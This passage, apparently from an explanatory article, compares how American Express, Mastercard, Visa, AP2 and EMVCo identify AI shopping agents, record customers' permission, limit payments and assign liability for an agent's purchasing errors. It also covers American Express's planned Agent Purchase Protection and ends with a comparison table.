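- **Mastercard** backs its tokens with "dispute support," in the words of Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce*. This could help a customer make her case, but it doesn't guarantee a refund.
- **Visa** sets standards for agents and makes the cardholder responsible for what they do.
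- **OpenAI** may share ChatGPT Wallet's records in a dispute. Chargeflow reports that its terms rule out deciding or paying for refunds unless the law requires it.

The older promises not to charge cardholders for fraud don't count either, because they cover only unauthorized use.

Mastercard's guide overstates what American Express has done by saying it "launched" the protection. American Express was apparently the first to promise it, but another company could still pay the first claim.

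### The argument over the closed loop

American Express's closed loop makes Agent Purchase Protection much easier to offer, because when the company issues the card, it can receive the purchase intent, approve the charge and pay the claim itself. Visa works with 14,500 financial institutions. To offer the same protection on every Visa card, it would have to decide whether the issuer, the merchant's bank or the agent's company should pay, and then get them to agree.

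A single bank could make the promise for its own Visa cards, but it would need agents to send it their customers' instructions and would have to fund the refunds from its share of the merchant fee.

The same structure limits who benefits from the planned protection, which excludes American Express cards issued by other banks. With those cards, American Express faces much the same coordination problem as Visa. The protection also excludes cards issued abroad.

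The other objection is that every company will build its own system. AP2's overview warns of a "patchwork of proprietary, closed-loop solutions," in which agents work with only some shops and payment methods. Small shops would suffer most, because they can't easily afford to support several systems.

Separate systems are already forming. Mastercard tells merchants that they should be registered separately for its own program, Visa's and American Express's. A merchant's payment company usually handles this, so Shop A may have little extra work. It is harder for developers because each network has its own approval process. American Banker reported that the Chinese network UnionPay released another protocol in the spring.

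Visa (2026) announced Intelligent Commerce Connect on 8 April, initially as a pilot. It is meant to give merchants and developers one connection that works with several networks and protocols. It is a partial solution because it can't make the networks agree on who pays for a mistake.

American Express can answer that its kit works with common protocols. The company contributed to AP2, uses Web Bot Auth and is one of EMVCo's owners. Shops can also process its tokens through their existing systems.

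This is a good answer for payments but a weaker one for the protection. To qualify, an agent must be connected to the ACE kit and send American Express the purchase intent. Suppose a developer supports only AP2, and a customer asks its agent for black shoes but the agent buys navy ones with her American Express card. Her signed AP2 mandate would show that she asked for black, but under the published terms she wouldn't be covered. American Express could fix this by accepting the mandate as a purchase intent.

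That would let American Express cover more agents without making every developer build a separate connection. It would also make the closed loop less of an advantage, because banks that issue Visa and Mastercard cards could use the same records to offer their own refunds.

The table compares the systems as of early December 2026.

| System | How it identifies the agent | How it records permission | How it limits payment | Who pays for an agent's error |
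|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Express ACE kit | Registers the agent and gives it an ID | Purchase intent and Proof of Intent Token | Payment token for a purchase intent | American Express has promised to cover eligible errors, but the protection hasn't started |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Certifies the agent, which signs its visits to shops | Intent data, with Verifiable Intent planned as proof | Token tied to the agent and its user | Its public rules don't address agents' errors |
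| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Approves the agent, which presents signed messages to shops | Cardholder's instructions, with consent and an expiry date | Token for a particular agent and instruction | The cardholder is responsible, though she might win an ordinary dispute |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Checks the agent's key against a signed mandate | Checkout Mandate and Payment Mandate | Conditions in the Payment Mandate, which applies to one cart | Left to payment companies and the law |
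| EMVCo draft framework | Left for possible later work | Shared record of the customer's instructions | Could track a budget across several purchases | Doesn't assign the loss |
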